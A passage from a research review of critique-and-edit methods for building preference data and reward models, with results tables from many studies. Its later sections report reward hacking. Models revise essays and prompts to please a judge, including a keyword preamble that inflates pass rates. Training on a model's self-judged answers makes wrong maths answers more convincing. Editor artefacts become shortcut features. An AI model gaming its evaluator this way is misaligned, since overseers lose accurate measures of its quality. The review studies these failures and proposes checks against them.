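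Still, the selected pairs make good training data. These are the scores behind their win over the larger human-labelled set, which came from HelpSteer3, with Qwen3-8B as the policy:

| Test | Untrained | 35,000 human-labelled pairs | 20,000 CAPS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
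| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

This is only limited evidence for synthetic data over human labels, because Wang and colleagues extracted the criteria from those same 35,000 human comparisons. The two datasets also have different prompts and answers, and each result comes from a single training run. In a fairer test with a fixed set of 5,000 criteria, training on 6,500 CAPS pairs gave a score of 32.3 on IFBench, compared with 31.3 for 10,000 human-labelled pairs, so the gain in efficiency looks modest.

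The ablations are more informative about the checks themselves. Here they are for IFBench and for PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal practice:

| How the pairs were selected | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| At random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Blind judge only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
| CAPS without the activation test or the ratio | 28.7 | 46.2 |
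| CAPS with the activation test only | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| CAPS with both checks, but no ranking | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| Full CAPS | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Together, the checks and the ranking add 6.3 points on IFBench but only 1.7 on PLawBench, possibly because a legal provision nearly always matters to a question written around it. These scores show that the checks pick out useful pairs, but not that the policy learned to cite sources because of pairs about citing sources. Showing that would require a separate test for each criterion.

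CAPS filters sampled answers instead of editing them, so its chosen and rejected answers can differ in every sentence. Wang and colleagues argue that edited pairs also have an attribution problem. They report that CLAIR, the revision method of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, achieved only 43% similarity between intended and actual attributions. But that figure seems to be the share of tokens that CLAIR's original and revised answers have in common, which doesn't measure attribution.

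The two approaches could be combined fairly easily. The critic's complaint could serve as the criterion, with one judge scoring whether the fridge is old and empty and another scoring the picture as a whole. The attribution ratio works on a single pair, but the activation test needs at least two outputs in each group. Checking an edited pair this way would take twelve judge calls. CAPS used about 5.4 million calls to produce some 2,000 medical pairs because it scores many answers that it never uses, and the estimated total cost was $1,600 to $1,900. Both of its judges are the same model with different prompts, so they could miss the same problems, and an editing pipeline that copied this design would run the same risk.

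### Giving the critique to the reward model

Including the critique in the reward model's input connects the critique more directly with the label. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model criticise each answer in 5,000 human-labelled pairs. They appended each critique to its answer and trained a reward model to score the two together. The same language model wrote the critiques used at test time.

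Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo reportedly raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.16 for a model built on LLaMA-2-7B and by 0.14 for one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model. (A plain average of the four categories in the results gives smaller gains, about 0.08 and 0.12.) Critiques from the weak LLaMA-2-7B-Chat made the smaller reward model worse on average. A model that had already been through preference training gained little or nothing.

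The benefit of critiques also shrank with more human data. With critiques from Command R+, a mid-strength critic, reward models trained with and without critiques were about equally accurate overall by 200,000 examples. But on Chat Hard, a category in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the advantage persisted at every training set size. This result is the most relevant to reward hacking, because a policy learns to exploit a reward model that favors superficially appealing answers.

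Some of the gain must come from the critic's own knowledge. Ye and colleagues argue against this explanation because Command R+ did badly on reasoning and Chat Hard when they asked it to score the answers directly. But they counted a pair as correct only if the better answer got a strictly higher score on a scale from 0 to 10, so every tie counted as an error. Accuracy on reasoning was 7%, far below chance, so there were probably many ties.

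*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a method that doesn't use a stronger teacher model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score with each one. Critic-RM drops a pair if the human-preferred answer doesn't get the higher average score. It then uses the same model to pick the best critiques or summarise them, and trains that model first to write critiques and later to score answers with the critique in view.

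Critic-RM scored 89.6% or 90.5% on RewardBench, depending on how the critiques were refined, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored 86.4%. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. On CrossEval, a benchmark further from the training data, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.0% or 74.7%. Critic-RM performed poorly without the filter for contradictory pairs, especially on Chat Hard. This somewhat supports dropping pairs when the critique and the label disagree, although Critic-RM compares critiques with human labels, which deserve more trust than ImageReward's.

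Better accuracy on unfamiliar and adversarial pairs suggests robustness, but neither study trained a policy against its reward model. Yu and colleagues came closest by using Critic-RM to choose the best of 16 answers, and its choices were better than an ordinary reward model's. Choosing among 16 answers is a much weaker test of a reward model than thousands of training steps, during which a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors.

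A reward model that reads a critique may still ignore it and score only the answer, which is also in its input. Researchers could test this by swapping in a critique that describes a different fault and checking whether the score changes. If it does, the critique is at least part of the reason for the label. They could run the same test on RPO by replacing ImageReward with a scorer that reads LLaVA-Critic's feedback, but a wrong critique could then corrupt both the edit and the label.

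## What happens when the critic or the editor makes a mistake?

An edited pair can go wrong even when the critique is right. Suppose a prompt asks for four handbags and the image shows two. The critic might miscount and tell the editor to remove one. The critic might correctly ask for two more, but the editor adds none. Or the editor might add both handbags but warp the table they stand on. All of these mistakes leave a pair that looks normal in the dataset, but they affect training differently.

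If the critic misdiagnoses an image, the editor can follow its instructions correctly and still produce a harmful preference pair. For example, if the prompt asks for four handbags and the edited image shows one, a pipeline that always prefers the edited image would teach the policy that "four handbags" means one. The critic can also report a fault in an image that has none. RPO makes this more likely because its instruction writer has to propose changes even when the image already matches the prompt.

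When the editor fails to carry out a correct instruction, the damage depends on what it does instead. If it returns the image unchanged, the policy learns nothing from the pair, because two identical images cancel out in the Diffusion-DPO margin. Repainting part of the image without adding the requested handbags is worse, because the only difference the policy can learn from may then be a slightly smoother table.

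If the edit fixes the fault but warps the table, the label covers both changes, and relabelling can't separate them.

### Separating the critic from the editor

A failed correction doesn't show whether the critic or the editor made the mistake. *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026) scores a model's verdict, explanation and correction separately on 670 flawed images, which tests the critic in some detail. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade et al., 2026) measures both the critic and the editor by changing only the instructions and keeping the images and the editor fixed.

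The experiment used GenEval, whose 553 short prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector and a colour classifier check each image, and GenEval records the reason for any failure, such as two handbags instead of the four specified. A program turned each reason into a correct instruction, such as adding two more handbags so that there are exactly four. A real critic could not work this way because it would not have the benchmark's verdict.

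Stable Diffusion 1.5 made four images for each prompt, or 2,212 in total, of which 1,324 failed. The baseline critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. It could request one edit, keep the image or send it for review, which also left it unchanged. The editor was VAREdit, another open model. The score is the average accuracy on six types of prompt:

| Source of the instructions | GenEval score | Images that went from fail to pass | Images that went from pass to fail |
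|---|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 42.2 | – | – |
| One generic instruction for every image | 49.9 | 246 | 63 |
| Baseline critic | 50.9 | 226 | 23 |
| Trained critic | 59.4 | 420 | 18 |
| Correct instructions | 64.3 | 512 | 0 |

(The zero is by design, because the correct instructions never touch an image that passes.)

The baseline critic's mistakes lowered the result by 13.4 points, from 64.3 to 50.9. But 812 of the 1,324 failed images, or 61%, still failed when the editor got a correct instruction. The editor can repair some of these with a different instruction, since a fault often has several possible fixes. A quarter of the images it repaired with the baseline critic's instructions were ones it failed to repair with the correct instruction.

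In 56% of the unrepaired images, an object that the editor should have added was still missing. Objects were in the wrong place in 18% and had the wrong colour in 17.5%. In 9.5%, the edit had broken a requirement that the original image met. This last figure understates the damage from editing, because GenEval checks only what the prompt mentions and would not detect, for example, that an edit had warped a table.

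Counting was the hardest task, with only 38 of 201 failures repaired. On a smaller sample, Agarwal and colleagues also tried discarding each failed image and generating a new one. This fixed 15 of 58 counting failures, compared with 13 for editing with correct instructions. Across all tasks, though, editing fixed 37% of failures and regenerating fixed 16%. So generating new images may be as good a source of counting pairs as editing, at least with this editor.

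### What the baseline critic got wrong

The baseline critic identified the right type of error and the right object in 39% of the failed images. It sent 35% for review, passed 12% as correct, and misdiagnosed 13%.

The critic's counting errors often led it to request the opposite of the needed edit. When the detector found too few objects, the critic asked the editor to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times. The detector may have caused some of these mismatches, because it counts only high-confidence detections and so can miss handbags that are there.

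With the generic instruction, the editor received no diagnosis, only the prompt and a request to make the image match it or leave the image alone if it already did. The editor repaired 20 more images this way than with the critic's help, but it also broke nearly three times as many correct ones, and the overall difference was not significant. The critic helped mainly by keeping the editor from changing correct images, which is useful but isn't what people usually mean by a good critique.

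### Training a better critic

The program that writes correct instructions can also label training data without extra annotation work. Agarwal and colleagues used it to label 1,530 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images made from separate prompts, then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on them to list every edit an image needed. On the failed test images, the fine-tuned model's diagnosis was exactly correct 70.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the same model before fine-tuning, using the same output format.

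GenEval's prompts follow templates, so a critic can guess many faults without looking at the image. A rule that always names the most common fault for that type of prompt is right on 49.1% of the faulty images. But it also reports a fault in every correct image, so it is right on only 29.4% of all 2,212 images, compared with 79.9% for the trained critic.

The trained critic also worked outside the conditions it was trained in:

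| Test | Original images | Baseline critic | Trained critic | Correct instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 72.0 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 81.2 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext as the editor | 42.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| T2I-CompBench's judges | 47.5 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

The editor's failures also persisted. With correct instructions, 68% of the failed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large images stayed unrepaired. FLUX.1 Kontext left 61% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 failures unrepaired, almost the same share as VAREdit.

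The correct instructions outperform the trained critic on GenEval, but this lead nearly disappears on T2I-CompBench, whose judges were not used to train the critic or write the instructions. Some of the lead on GenEval therefore probably came from satisfying GenEval's detector in particular.

A small human evaluation gave a similar result. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each image, checked 40 supposed repairs per method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The annotator confirmed 80% of the baseline critic's repairs, 60% of the trained critic's and 70% of those from correct instructions. Applying these rates to all supposed repairs and subtracting the images each method broke gives 158, 234 and 358 net corrections, respectively. This puts the trained critic's lead over the baseline at 3.4% of all images, compared with 9.0% according to GenEval.

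With samples this small, the gap between 80% and 60% could be due to chance. The ranking by net corrections still holds, though, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the annotator confirmed 58 of 60 repairs from a separate sample. The verdicts may be unreliable mostly on the older generator's messier pictures.

### What would these edits be worth as training data?

Agarwal and colleagues trained no generator on their edited images, so anything their results imply about preference pairs is an inference. Still, the counts are informative. The baseline critic edited 763 images:

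| Original | Edited | Number | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 226 | 30% |
| Passes | Fails | 23 | 3% |
| Fails | Fails | 472 | 62% |
| Passes | Passes | 42 | 6% |

Only 30% of the edits turned a failure into a pass, and 514 of them (67%) left the verdict unchanged. Marking every edited image as chosen would therefore often teach an unintended difference.

Those two thirds of the pairs can still be useful. An image that goes from two handbags to three still fails, but it is closer to matching the prompt. T2I-CompBench's judges give graded scores, and on the images the judges could assess, the baseline critic's edits raised the score 382 times and lowered it 101 times. At least half of the 763 edits therefore helped by that measure. If a pipeline has to pick a winner without checking, the edited image is the better choice, though the policy would still learn from many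 incomplete corrections.

The counts also give a rough split of mistakes between the critic and the editor. The critic named the right error and object in about 522 of the 698 failed images it edited, and misdiagnosed the other 176 or so. Even if every successful repair came from the 522, nearly 300 of those correct diagnoses led to no repair. The editor isn't responsible for all of these, because the baseline critic could name only one fault per image, and more than a quarter of the failed training images needed two edits.

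One might expect the trained critic to produce much cleaner pairs, but it doesn't. It edited about 1,236 images and repaired 420, which is 34%, hardly better than the baseline's 30%. It attempts many failures that the baseline critic left alone, and the editor can't fix most of them. After adjusting for the human evaluation, the shares fall to about 20% for the trained critic and 24% for the baseline. (These could be too low, since the annotator did not look for repairs that the detector had missed.)

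The trained critic yields more pairs than the baseline critic once the pairs are filtered. If a pipeline kept only the edits that changed the verdict, and flipped the labels of those that made the image worse, the baseline critic would supply 249 pairs and the trained critic 438 from the same 2,212 images.

### Finding faults and fixing them in text

Language models have usually found it harder to find a fault than to correct it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time struggled to locate even clear-cut mistakes in a chain of reasoning. When told where the mistake was, the models did better on all five reasoning tasks in the study.

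Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) got a starker result in *RefineBench*, using newer models and 1,000 problems in fields from law to mathematics, each graded with a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 percentage points over five turns, to 31.3%, when it had to find its own faults. When the researchers told models which checklist items they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. But that feedback comes from the same checklist that determines the grade, so it's close to giving the model the answer.

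Text editors also fail when the feedback leaves them more work to do. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a feedback model that saw the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. It explained what was wrong without revealing the final answer, and the solver had up to ten chances to correct itself. Every solver's accuracy levelled off below what it could have reached by using all the feedback. The researchers classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made at the end of four of the tests. On each test, between 63% and 100% of these errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and bad feedback caused most of the rest.

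These models are from 2025, and current ones may be better at both jobs. The pattern suggests that a text editor can reliably add a missing legal argument when the critique spells it out, but is less reliable at redoing a proof after being told that step three is wrong. An image editor seems to have trouble even when the instruction is fully explicit.

### Checking the edits

The obvious safeguard is to check each edit before using it. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this when building preference pairs for FaithRewriter, a language model that expands short prompts for an image generator. In each pair, the rejected prompt produced a visibly flawed image, and the chosen prompt is a corrected version. A pair is kept only if a vision-language model confirms from a new image that the flaw is gone, the user's original request is intact and nothing else has gone wrong.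 Unlike a single overall score, these checks distinguish a failed correction from problems the edit introduced.

Only 35–45% of the candidates were kept, though many of the others were dropped because the first image had no clear fault. When a model was trained on the chosen prompts alone, the checks raised its score on the team's own benchmark by 1.5 to 3.8 points, depending on which of three models judged. The gain is modest given how much data was discarded, but the checks run only once, before training.

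Other pipelines guard against more specific mistakes:

- *OSPO* (2025) asks a set of questions about both images. It drops the pair if the preferred image scores too low overall, or if the rejected image passes every question. The latter rule would remove pairs in which the critic "corrected" an image that had no fault.
- *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) describes a checking model trained partly on examples where no edit had taken place, so that it learns to recognise an editor that did nothing. For successful edits, it writes an instruction that matches what actually changed. A critique-and-edit pipeline could store that description alongside the original critique.
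- Reddy and colleagues, who made the matched pairs of correct and misspelled words, required the checking model to report a confidence above a threshold such as 70 out of 100 as well as a pass.

Checking can remove bad pairs but not replace them, which skews the data toward faults the editor can easily fix. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, counting accounts for 15% of the failures but only 7% of the repairs made with correct instructions. A filtered dataset would have the fewest examples for the prompts where the generator most needs them. Fixing this requires either a better editor or another source of pairs for those prompts.

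A model can also get worse when the edits it trains on are correct. When Liu and colleagues trained SDXL with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on their filtered pairs for compositional prompts, it got worse at counting. Bad edits probably weren't the main reason, because their two-way loss improved counting on the same data.

### Letting the critic abstain

A critic that is allowed to leave images unedited avoids some mistakes. The baseline critic left 823 correct images unedited. It edited the other 65 and broke 23 of them (35%).

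Caution has a price, since the same critic also left 626 of the 1,324 failed images unedited. Training can shift the balance. When Agarwal and colleagues trained their critic for longer, exact diagnoses on a development set rose from 65.5% to 68.2%, but the share of correct images that it edited rose from 10% to 20%. They had decided in advance to accept no more than 10%, and used the earlier version. (The development set had only 40 correct images, so these shares are rough.)

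It makes sense for the critic to abstain more readily when building training data than when correcting images for a user. If the critic abstains, the user is left with a faulty image, but a data pipeline loses only one pair out of many thousands.

### Auditing by hand

Automated checks may miss errors that the checker shares with the critic or the editor, so it helps if people look at a sample. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it concerns image-text retrieval, where a model searches for the picture that matches a caption or the reverse. When the search returns a near miss, RePair edits it to match the query and trains the search model on both versions. For the query "playing chess alone", it might remove all but one player from a photograph of several.

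A language model first checks that the near miss really is wrong. The editor then makes three attempts, and RePair keeps the one closest to the original, without checking that the edit worked. Human annotators judged 800 of the resulting pairs on five yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Edited captions | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Was the original really wrong? | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Does the edited version match the query? | 96.5% | 95.0% |
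| Is the rest of the content preserved? | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Is the edit confined to the fault? | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Is the pair a valid contrast overall? | 95.5% | 89.5% |

Overall, 92.5% of the pairs were valid. Of the other 60, 34 didn't fully match the query. In 21, all of them images, the editor had rebuilt the scene instead of changing the faulty part. One had a visible artefact, and in the last four it was debatable whether the original had been wrong.

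RePair's 95% success rate for image edits and the 39% that Agarwal and colleagues got from correct instructions come from very different tasks. RePair starts from photographs that nearly match an ordinary caption, and a person decides whether the edited version matches closely enough. GenEval requires exact counts and positions, and many of Stable Diffusion 1.5's failed images lack whole objects. RePair also used a newer editor, from the FLUX.2 family. An audit of one pipeline is therefore weak evidence about another, so anyone building preference pairs should audit their own.

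A small random sample is enough for this. Checking 800 pairs would estimate the share that are valid to within about two percentage points, and checking 200 would show whether it is closer to 90% or 30%. Asking separate questions is worth the extra effort because the answers show which component to replace. For RePair, the answers suggest replacing the image editor.

Replacing that editor with InstructPix2Pix erased the gain from the edited pairs. When searching a set of COCO photographs by caption, the search model ranked the right image first 44.15% of the time without edited pairs and 46.11% with the original editor's pairs. With InstructPix2Pix's pairs, the figure was 43.86%, slightly worse than with none.

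## Can critique-and-edit data cause reward hacking of its own?

Critique-and-edit data can cause reward hacking in two ways. When a pipeline revises an output over several rounds, the editor may gradually come to favor whatever changes raise the critic's score. And when the policy trains on the finished pairs, it may copy the editor's habits instead of the corrections. Both problems can occur even when every critique is right and every edit succeeds, so checking the edits one by one could miss them.

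### Revising to please the critic

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays. The same model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and as author, rewriting the essay in response. After five rounds, 23 paid annotators with a background in the humanities scored the originals and the revisions with the same scoring guide. Three annotators scored each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

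GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only quality that both rated as continuing to improve. For depth, detail and style, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first round, or saw the essays get worse. GPT-4 also overrated its own revisions, but by less, and the human scores for them were still rising near the end.

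Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and author share blind spots because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a separate copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one essay at a time, without the conversation, produced scores close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 simply couldn't detect that the essays had stopped improving, this copy should have overrated them too.

The amount of conversation history the judge and the author see seems to matter a lot. Pan and colleagues let each see either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per condition, the study could have missed a modest gap.

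A fairly easy way to guard against reward hacking is to have a judge score the final version without seeing the revision history. RPO has little need for this because it edits each image once and uses different models as critic and editor. *Refine-n-Judge* is at greater risk because it can refine an answer for up to ten rounds.

### Do newer models still do this?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. The closest newer experiment is by Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*. They used Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor for 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences, and compared the review scores before and after ten rounds of editing:

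| Edits allowed | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same paper, reviewed again) | 27% | 28% |
| No explicit rule about deeper changes | 31% | 25% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

The paper's main finding is that cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any edits, so the effect is real but small. It was larger for papers that had originally been rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

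Allowing the editor to invent results didn't help further. It mostly added methodological detail instead of fabricating evidence, perhaps because of its safety training, and these additions may have contradicted other parts of the paper. Hatzel and colleagues didn't have human reviewers read the edited papers, so they can't say how much of the increase came from gaming and how much from clearer writing.

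*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) compared a judge's scores with an expert's. GPT-5.6-era models drafted patent applications and revised them for four rounds, with either a judge's written report or only a general request to improve the draft. At the lowest reasoning setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with the report and to 6.33 without it, so most of the gain didn't depend on the critique.

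A patent attorney scored a set of the drafts 1.85 points lower than the judge on average. This doesn't prove hacking, because a judge that is equally generous to every draft can still rank them correctly. The two rankings agreed fairly well on the quality of the figures, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims (which define what a patent protects) and 0.04 for how well the application would survive examination. These estimates are rough because they come from 22 comparisons. Still, this judge's scores seem unlikely to guide an editor toward stronger claims.

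In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), a language model's scores guided the refinement of replies to political narratives, and human raters confirmed the improvement. In 960 comparisons, two raters reliably preferred the refined reply when the model's scores for the two replies were far apart, but had no consistent preference when the scores were close. The researchers had revised their prompts after an earlier round of human checks, which probably helped.

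None of these newer studies repeats GPT-3.5's result, where quality fell while the score rose. They suggest that modern critics still inflate scores somewhat, by an amount that depends on what they are judging.

### Overfitting to a judge's wording

A more blatant case comes from a production system for reviewing contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that resembles critique and editing, except that it edits the reviewing model's prompt. A critic diagnoses the reviewer's failures, an optimiser rewrites the prompt, and a judge compares the reviewer's explanations with human-written ones.

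The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of these keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision at finding defects didn't change.

Some of the increase may have corrected an unfairly low starting score, since Wahi also reports that this kind of judge failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. The figures are also unreliable, because the test suites that scored explanations had at most 19 cases each, and no single suite of that size can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. Even so, the loop clearly raised the score without making defect detection more accurate.

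When a checker rejected a draft, the optimiser kept the objections in its conversation while it tried again. Wahi acknowledges that this can make the loop converge on drafts that satisfy the grader rather than the task, which is consistent with the effect of shared history on the college essays.

A follow-up by Wahi, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), points out that an exploit in a reused prompt can affect every later answer, whereas an exploit in one conversation may spoil one answer. Critic and editor prompts are reused this way, across perhaps 100,000 pairs, so anyone who tunes them to raise a reward model's score should check the resulting edits with a measure other than that model. Zhao and colleagues used a mild form of this score-based selection when they chose Qwen as RPO's instruction writer because its edits scored highest.

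### Training on the judge's verdicts

So far, the exploit has stayed in the text or the prompt. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained it into a model's weights. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

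Models that played no part in the training also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% after training, up from 76%, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, up from 48%. Even when judges from three model families had to agree, they accepted 55%. When Zhou labelled the pairs with the known answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's scores weren't inflated, so the judge's verdicts caused the problem, not DPO.

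There is a simple limit on how large this gap can get. Let $A$ be the share of answers that are correct, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is $A(1-M) + (1-A)F$, so it exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-A)F - AM \le 1-A$$

With 20% accuracy, the gap can be as large as 80 points. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning in writing. When a model reasoned step by step and got 84% right, the gap was only about 9 points. A strong policy therefore has little to exploit on easy problems, but it could have much more to exploit on problems it usually gets wrong.

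Zhou also found a remedy, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer first. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was asked to recompute the solution while looking at the answer. This experiment involved no editing, but a pipeline that lets a judge relabel its pairs has the same weakness. The remedy would help when there is a definite answer, but not for an essay or a picture.

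### The editor's trace as a shortcut

Even with a perfectly honest critic, the editor can also introduce a shortcut feature, meaning a property that predicts the preference label but is irrelevant to quality. For example, an image editor might leave a slight blur, or a text editor might often open with a certain phrase. Either trace becomes a shortcut if the edited output is usually preferred.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived a formula for how well such a feature predicts the label. Imagine someone guessing which output in each pair was chosen. They pick the one with the trace and toss a coin if both outputs have it or neither does. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen outputs with the trace and $p_r$ the share of rejected outputs with it. The guesser's accuracy is

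$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

(The absolute value covers traces that are more common in rejected outputs. The guesser should then pick the output without the trace.)

Curci and colleagues assume in their proof that two models write the two outputs independently. That is false for an edited pair, where one output comes from the other, but the formula doesn't need the assumption. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen output has the trace, $b$ the share in which only the rejected output has it, and $m$ the share in which both do. The guesser is right in all of the first group, wrong in all of the second, and right half the time in the rest:

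$$\text{Acc} = a + \frac{1}{2}(1-a-b) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

Since $p_c = a+m$ and $p_r = b+m$, the difference $p_c - p_r$ is also $a-b$. Pairs in which both outputs have the trace cancel out, so only the two rates matter, however similar the outputs are.

Now suppose the trace is in every edited image and no original. If the edited image always wins, then $p_c = 1$ and $p_r = 0$, and the trace predicts the label perfectly. If a reward model relabels the pairs and the edited image wins 60% of the time, roughly as in RPO, then $p_c = 0.6$ and $p_r = 0.4$, and the accuracy falls to 60%. A less common trace predicts less, assuming that it has no effect on which image wins:

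| Share of edited images with the trace | Accuracy if edits always win | Accuracy if edits win 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 20% | 60% | 52% |

Besides correcting labels, relabelling makes some edited images losers, so a trace found in every edit no longer predicts the label perfectly. Dropping the pairs that relabelling would flip loses this advantage, because the edited image then wins every remaining pair.

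The 60% figure may understate the risk, because the policy also sees the prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for lettering and half for a certain number of objects, and the edited image wins 90% of the lettering pairs but 30% of the counting pairs, or 60% overall. A policy that associates the trace with good lettering and bad counting can predict 90% of the lettering labels and 70% of the counting labels, or 80% on average. Curci and colleagues make the same point about formatting, which often varies between maths and other subjects.

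When several features predict the preference label, the policy may learn the one that recurs across pairs. If an edit empties a refrigerator and also adds blur, both changes predict the label for that pair. The next correction might add a handbag but introduce the same blur, so the training signal for blur stays consistent over thousands of pairs. Small edits help by limiting where the editor can leave artifacts, unless the artifacts cover the whole image.

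### What happens when one model always wins?

Curci and colleagues tested how training is affected when a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family writes every rejected answer, with no judge. Under the delta learning hypothesis, a policy can learn from the difference in quality between the two models. The pairs involve no edits, but they have the same weakness as a pipeline whose edits always win, because an answer's source always determines whether it is chosen.

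They compared these pairs with a dataset that has the same prompts, answers from many models, and labels from a language model acting as judge. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Policy | Many models and a judge | Qwen3-4B always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
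| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Four other pairs of models also gave weak results on average. During training on fixed pairs, the policies' implicit rewards favoured the chosen answer about 27% more often than during training on the original dataset, yet the policies did worse on the benchmarks. We would expect this if the policies were learning to tell the two models in each pair apart.

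The models were often easy to tell apart by the length or formatting of their answers. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs in the original dataset. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length, but they differed in formatting. On maths problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold type, bullet points and boxed answers ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, picked as an extreme case, the figure was 100%.

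Curci and colleagues didn't remove these features and retrain, so they haven't shown that formatting caused the poor results. The original dataset also had a judge, which could explain much of its lead. To separate the two explanations, they drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, still without judging individual answers. The gain for Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.55 points with the average fixed pair to 1.45 with the nine models. Gemma2-2B's gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 and Qwen1.5-4B's from 0.15 to 0.54, while Mistral-7B's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Using more models seems to help a bit, but the three policies that improved gained only about a fifth to a half as much as they did from the original dataset.

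### Do more generators help or hurt?

An earlier study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 prompts and several sources of preference pairs. They then tried 100 harmful requests on each model, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the average shares of attacks that succeeded:

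| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset | The policy's own | 57% |
| A larger model's | The policy's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | The policy's own | 54% |
| Best of six similar-sized models, by reward model | Worst of the six | 28% |
| Best of eleven models, by reward model | Worst of the eleven | 22% |
| Human-preferred answer from the existing dataset | The other answer from that dataset | 26% |
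| Best of the policy's own, by reward model | Worst of the policy's own | 14% |

All six models were safest when they learned only from their own answers, but the ranking depends on the safety measure. By a cruder measure that looks for stock refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against models trained only on their own answers and 36% of the time against those trained on the pool of eleven.

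The two studies' findings are consistent when we consider which models wrote each side of the pairs. Both found that fixed roles worked badly and that a pool of models with a judge or reward model did better. With a pool, the same model could write chosen answers for some prompts and rejected answers for others. Wang and colleagues got their best results with a single model on both sides, which Curci and colleagues didn't try. Performance seems to depend on whether the two sides look alike, rather than on the number of generators itself.

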